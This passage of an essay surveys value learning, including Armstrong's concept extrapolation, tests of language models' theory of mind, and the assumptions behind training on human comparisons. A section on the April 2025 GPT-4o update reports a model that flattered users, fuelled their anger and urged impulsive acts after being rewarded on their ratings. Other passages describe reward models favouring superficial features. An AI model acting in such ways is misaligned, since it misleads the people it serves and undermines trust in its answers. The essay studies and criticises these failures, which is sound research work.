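After publishing the agenda, Armstrong kept working on its parts. When a reader considering joining the work asked for open problems, he suggested making the ideas in the toy model of the robot that sorts cubes and eggs work better and more generally. By September 2022 he had moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to Aligned AI, a for-profit company, and was focusing on concept extrapolation.

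This partly continued the agenda. Armstrong described value extrapolation, the part of concept extrapolation that deals with values, as including almost all his earlier ideas. He thought good methods for it would make it much easier to build fragments of people's mental models into a machine's values. The agenda had treated extending preferences to new situations as one step, mostly a job for ordinary machine learning, but he now regarded it as the central problem in making AI safe.

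The work starts from what Armstrong calls model splintering, which happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. He gave AXRP the example of an AI that learns from pictures of faces, where every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". During training, the AI earns the same reward whether it uses the face or the word. If it later learns to change the words, it can write "happy" on a picture of a miserable person, which would earn the reward if the word is what counts but not if the face is. Aligned AI published a test based on this problem. To pass, a system must detect that the features no longer match and produce several candidates for what its reward might have meant.

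A simpler experiment showed why finding the right candidates is difficult. Each training picture contains one handwritten digit above another, and the two always match, so a zero sits above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also use the upper left curve of a zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If it is then given many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, they are evidence that the top and bottom digits are the features that matter. If the new pictures instead mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, they are evidence for separating the halves. A program can therefore use unlabelled examples to find which possible meanings now give different answers, but not which one people intended.

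Armstrong hoped that the same approach would help with symbol grounding. An AI that learns from videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, because that goal fits its training perfectly. He believed that an AI with a good model of the world would also find the intended goal fairly easily, that real people should be happy, since it fits the training better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons do. He had not proved this, and said that alignment would be easier or harder depending on the result.

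Armstrong's company had got its image methods to work with standard training techniques, and planned to extend them to programs that act, such as players of the video game CoinRun. Programs trained on this game generally learned to run to the right, where the coin always was during training, and ignored the coin when someone moved it. Extending the methods to human values would be a much larger step. A designer can decide that the coin was the goal in CoinRun, but people may have no settled view about what their values imply in a new situation. Armstrong mentioned starting with a person's basic preferences and fitting them to her meta-preferences, or starting with the meta-preferences and fitting the rest to them. He did not know which would work better, and expected to learn more from experiments than from theory.

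## Do language models already supply these assumptions?

In 2019 Armstrong expected that human theory of mind would be very hard to build into an AI and that engineers would have to do it deliberately. A reader of *Ultra-simplified research agenda* thought this was the weakest part of his argument. People recognise cats without being able to explain how, yet programs learned to do it from examples. The methods that worked best for cats also worked for many other things. Someone who replied to the reader accepted that such methods might work for theory of mind too, with the right training data. But the methods would still not settle what people want where their values are underdefined.

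Large language models have since trained on a great deal of such data, because novels, advice columns and online quarrels are full of people explaining themselves and judging one another. A value learner could use what the models have learned to predict what people would say about someone's values. Those predictions could be accurate even when what people would say is wrong. Even correct knowledge of someone's values doesn't guarantee that training will make a model act on them. A con man, for example, may know exactly what his victim wants and use that knowledge to rob her.

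### Tests of belief and desire

Most tests of theory of mind in machines are about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them at understanding irony and other non-literal speech.

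However, models failed when Tomer Ullman changed the stories slightly so that nobody in them had a false belief any more, for instance by making a mislabelled bag transparent. Later researchers attributed many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, which a text-only model learns about only through descriptions.

Newer tests cover more than false beliefs. *CogToM* (2026) has over 8,000 questions in two languages, based on 46 kinds of task. The 22 models it tested, including GPT-5.1, did well on some kinds and had persistent trouble with others. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions in which models play characters and put each character's thoughts into words before speaking. Even strong models did worse than people on this test, especially on false beliefs.

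Mistakes about a person's beliefs lead to mistakes about their desires. Observers of the man looking for lunch inferred that he wanted Mexican food because they realised he had hoped to find the Mexican truck round the corner. A model that misjudged what he expected to find there could easily conclude that he wanted Korean food.

High scores are also hard to interpret. A task that reveals something about a four-year-old may reveal much less about a language model trained on many discussions of that task. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), critics also object that most tests measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict behaviour from stated beliefs. A machine that helps people would need "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to the person it is dealing with.

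### What models infer from choices

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that bear more directly on values. In the first, models predicted which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems. The researchers compared these predictions with people's real choices and with a simple standard of rationality, choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. For example, an even chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so this standard favors it over a certain $5.

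The second experiment reversed the task. In an earlier study by Alan Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet and giving up two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. Liu and colleagues had the models compare the same choices two at a time, then turned the answers into a ranking.

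The table shows correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Predicted gambles and people's real choices | Predicted gambles and expected value | Inferences about sweets and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | .46 | .57 | .66 |
| Llama-3-70B | .62 | .80 | .92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .58 | .76 | .92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | .64 | .93 | .95 |
| GPT-4o | .61 | .94 | .97 |

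People's choices had a correlation of only .48 with expected value, so the models predicted that people would choose far more rationally than they did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Yet GPT-4o drew almost the same conclusions about sweets as people did. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, its conclusions still correlated with people's at .87. Liu and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that people, too, treat others as nearly rational when interpreting their choices, even though they often choose irrationally themselves. The models seem to have learned to judge people as people judge each other, including the tendency to overestimate how rational others are.

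This is close to what Armstrong wanted, since he proposed that a machine should judge people as they judge one another. But a learner that overestimates people's rationality will mistake some of their errors for preferences. If it assumes that the student considered her offer carefully, it will take the $20 as a good measure of how much she likes the chocolates.

The experiment cannot show how often this happens, because the .97 figure measures only agreement with other observers. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $12 may have made a mistake or may dislike risk.

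Liu and colleagues ran the inference experiment in spring 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Some newer studies suggest that the excess of rationality persists. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering chose the gamble with the highest expected gain unless instructed otherwise. These were the models' own choices, but a model that predicted people's choices from its own would overestimate their rationality. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports a study in which AI systems overestimated how strategically people think.

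*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which used models in place of participants in business experiments, shows that "more rational than people" is only a rough description of how models behave. In one experiment, people forecast a series of numbers and decided how far to adjust each forecast after a surprise. On a scale from 0 (ignore the surprise) to 1 (adjust fully), the best adjustment was 0 for a stable series and 0.94 for an unstable one. People adjusted by 0.59 and 0.89. Like people, the models adjusted too much for the stable series and too little for the unstable one. But they adjusted less than people in both cases, so they were closer to the best adjustment for the stable series and further from it for the unstable one.

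### Bias or preference

No published study appears to have tested whether language models sort the influences on people's behaviour into biases and preferences the same way people do.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it studies the models' own choices. The models had instructions about what to prioritise, so the researchers knew which preferences the models were supposed to have. They fitted a formula with one set of numbers for preferences and another for flaws in decision-making. Fitting both sets predicted new choices better than fitting only the preferences, and better than assuming the instructed preferences and fitting only the flaws.

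Those results suggest that the models departed from their instructions both in what they pursued and in how well they pursued it. But the researchers had to choose formulas for the preferences and the flaws in advance, and they acknowledge that a poor choice may explain some of the departures. The problem is harder with people because nobody has given them a list of priorities to start from.

To test models' judgements about people, researchers could start with Armstrong's two film scenes, the wheel and the bar with nuts, and ask whether the change in price in each shows a bias or a taste. Current models would probably pass, because textbooks describe anchoring at length. The test would be more informative if it included influences that no textbook mentions, such as daylight in a flat, and cases where people disagree, such as the man ashamed of his attraction to other men. When people disagree,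 a good model would report the disagreement, because giving a single verdict would mean choosing between the observers without saying so.

Another reader of *Ultra-simplified research agenda* suggested inferring a person's preferences under several theories of mind and trusting the conclusions they all shared. Language models make this easy to try, since one can ask a model to interpret the same behaviour as a liberal would and then as a conservative would. The shared conclusions would be safer than either set alone, but they would still include any mistake that both observers made.

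Armstrong trusts human observers because their minds resemble those of the people they judge, but this reason does not extend to language models. We should trust a language model's judgements only to the extent that they have matched people's, and a good match on questions about sweets is weak evidence of a match on questions about shame or religion.

Models share some human biases. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found anchoring in all ten models it tested, and the effect was nearly five times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Fable 5. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested older models and found that their answers tended to resemble people's on questions about preferences and to be more rational on questions about beliefs. A model can be prone to anchoring and still call it a bias, as most people do. But if it reads about the student's $20 offer and then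 estimates what the chocolates are worth to her, the number may bias its estimate too.

### The assumption behind training on comparisons

Companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train chatbots to act on what people want. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, r. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

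To get from choices to scores, they usually assume that a person picks answer a over answer b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Baker and colleagues used this kind of rule for dots in mazes. If the two scores are equal, people pick each answer half the time. If answer a scores one point more, they pick it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores three points more, 95 percent. The rule allows for random errors, which become rarer as the difference grows, but not for errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

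Suppose a man asks for an opinion on his business plan, and gets one frank answer and one flattering answer. On reflection, readers like him would value the frank answer at 1.5 and the flattering one at 1. But while they are comparing the two, the praise adds a point to the flattering answer's appeal, so they choose as if it were worth 2. They pick it with probability

e² / (e² + e^1.5) = 62 percent.

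A reward model fitted to these choices will score the flattering answer half a point higher, when it should score it half a point lower. Collecting a million more comparisons would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong scores.

Other readers might enjoy praise for its own sake and really value the flattering answer at 2. They would also pick it 62 percent of the time, so the comparisons cannot distinguish them from readers whom the praise has misled. Training on comparisons settles this problem, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's, with the normative assumption that people place more value on the answer they pick more often. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise notes that such models of choice cannot identify a person's preferences without more structure.

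The reward model can add errors of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied superficial features of answers, such as wordiness, one at a time and compared people's preferences with those of reward models. On average, the features had a correlation of .36 with the reward models' preferences and −.12 with people's, so people if anything slightly disliked them. One cause was that, in the training data, the features were more common in the answers people had chosen than in those they had rejected. People may have chosen those answers for other reasons, but the reward models learned to favor the features.

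A comparison also doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed written descriptions by 1,500 people from 75 countries of what they wanted from AI systems. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the descriptions, but people meant different things by it. The researchers doubt that a single reward model could capture these differences.

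### A flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

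The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much the ratings contributed. The case is a plausible example of a systematic error turning into a reward, but it does not prove that this was the main cause of the flattery.

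OpenAI's checks before the release relied on the same assumption as the reward. The automated tests gave good results, but none measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. The company later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

The users' approval was real, so OpenAI needed some other reason to call the result a mistake. It appealed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages flattery. This is also a normative assumption, and it came from the company. Most users would probably agree with it if they thought about it, but OpenAI could not have learned that by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

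OpenAI's first statement offered a different standard. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the blogger Willison quoted the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This standard favours a user's later verdict over her first reaction, much as Armstrong's use of regret does. Later verdicts would help with advice that turns out badly, but some people never find out that an answer flattered them. OpenAI also conceded, in its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

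An earlier version of GPT-4o came closest to people's inferences in the experiment with sweets. A later version flattered people even though it could infer what they wanted, and that ability may have made the flattery more effective.

### Asking people what they endorse

Clicks have the same weakness as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Recommended Selves* (2026) considers recommender systems, which choose the articles and videos people see, mostly based on what they have clicked on or watched before. Someone may keep opening articles about what forgotten celebrities look like now and still wish he didn't. The paper argues that no system can infer this second-order preference from his behaviour, so a system designed to respect it would almost have to ask him. It should also tell him why it shows him what it does.

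Under that proposal, the system would give more weight to what people say about their own desires than to their clicks. This seems right for someone who complains about wasted evenings, but less so for someone who says he wants more foreign news because it sounds respectable. In the second case, the system would need to know whether he endorses that wish in private.

A system can suggest reasons to a person instead of asking for them directly. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that expresses its guesses about a person's preferences in ordinary language, so that the person can edit them. To generate candidate reasons, it prompts a language model to imagine a large and varied group of people choosing between two items, such as films, and to propose short reasons for choosing each. The instructions exclude judgements of quality, such as better acting, and reasons that apply only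 to those two items.

The suggestions come from the model's representation of why people choose things, so the system uses theory of mind to prompt self-explanation. The system relies on people to recognise their own reasons. They can reject a clearly wrong suggestion, but may accept a plausible one that had nothing to do with their choice. A shopper who took the stockings on the right would probably have accepted "prefers soft fabrics" as a reason.

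Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that encourages people to reflect before it learns from them. In their main study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples on a small shared farm was behaving respectfully. The procedure had four steps:

1. The participant comments on a few varied examples of the character's behaviour.
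2. A language model guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The participant says why each one matters or doesn't.
3. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks for a verdict and a reason.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples.

Another nine people did the same for dilemmas facing a self-driving car. Across the two studies, the system predicted people's verdicts 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a version without the reflective conversation. The sample was small, and all the participants came from one university.

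Blair and colleagues assume that people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences as they think, and that reflection produces better ones. The researchers tested their system on 50 verdicts that each participant gave after the conversation. If the model's suggestions had changed what someone meant by "respectful", her later verdicts would have reflected the change, and the system would have scored well by predicting its own influence. Asking some participants for verdicts before the conversation as well would show how much their verdicts had changed. Armstrong would be wary of the whole procedure, since he prefers short questions that leave a person's views as they were.

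*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that talking to an AI will change what people want and proposes constraints on which changes a designer should allow. For example, the person should endorse the change on reflection, the AI's influence should stay within limits, and the person's preferences should be consistent with one another. A system that people use briefly may need little constraint, while one that adapts to them over years would need much more. The paper calls these constraints meta-preferences, but the designers choose them, whereas in Armstrong's agenda a meta-preference belongs to the person whose values the machine is learning. The paper acknowledges that the constraints are normative choices that others could make differently.

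### Which value is wiser?

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents the most ambitious of these methods. It aims to combine many people's values without averaging them or putting them to a vote. The method produces a moral graph, a record of which values people consider wiser than others in particular circumstances.

They tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant then discussed with a GPT-4 chatbot how an AI should respond.

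People often began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot then asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It kept only the things that mattered to them for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but looking for a place where they can talk intimately reflects something she values. The chatbot wrote the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97 percent of participants arrived at a card.

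Participants then judged other people's values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count the person as wiser if the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. If most of those who judged a story said the person had become wiser, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new.

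The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a situation. Each value passes part of its score to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose many people think it is wiser to help the girl weigh her options than to quote rules to her, and a smaller group thinks it wiser still to help her find someone who has faced the same choice. This last value also gets support from everyone who favoured weighing options over rules, although most of them never considered it.

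This lets a few people with relevant experience influence the result. Sixty conversations came from participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank results as the graph grew, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. A small group's mistaken judgement could spread in the same way. The method also depends on people agreeing with chains of judgements that nobody made as a whole, and the study gives some evidence that they do, but only for one step.

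About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought that their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The arrows formed only one small circle, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before it. These results show that people from across American politics could accept the graph, which matters if it is going to guide a public system, but they don't show that the values at the top are wiser.

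The method depends on several of the assumptions that Armstrong considered. It assumes that people can accurately report what they attend to when they choose. This is reasonable for considerations they can notice and name, but the study did not compare the cards with how people behave. The method also treats a judgement about wisdom as a better guide than a preference, which gives a kind of meta-preference authority over the values it ranks. Finally, it assumes that strangers can judge whether someone has grown wiser. In research on the true self, people tended to see a change as authentic if they approved of where it led, and the same tendency could affect these judgements.

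The stories are the weakest point. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so a participant who agreed may have been responding to how the story was told. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this and call for research into how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to ask GPT-4 to write the same change in reverse, with the supposedly wiser value coming first. If people approved of both versions, we could learn little about either value from their answers.

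Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on the graph when they published it, so they could not say whether people would want to use one. They suggested that a more capable AI might one day add its own values and arrows to the graph for people to check. Those people would then be judging stories written by a model that is even better at writing them. In a July 2025 post on the Meaning Alignment Institute's blog, the three of them announced a broader programme to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value.
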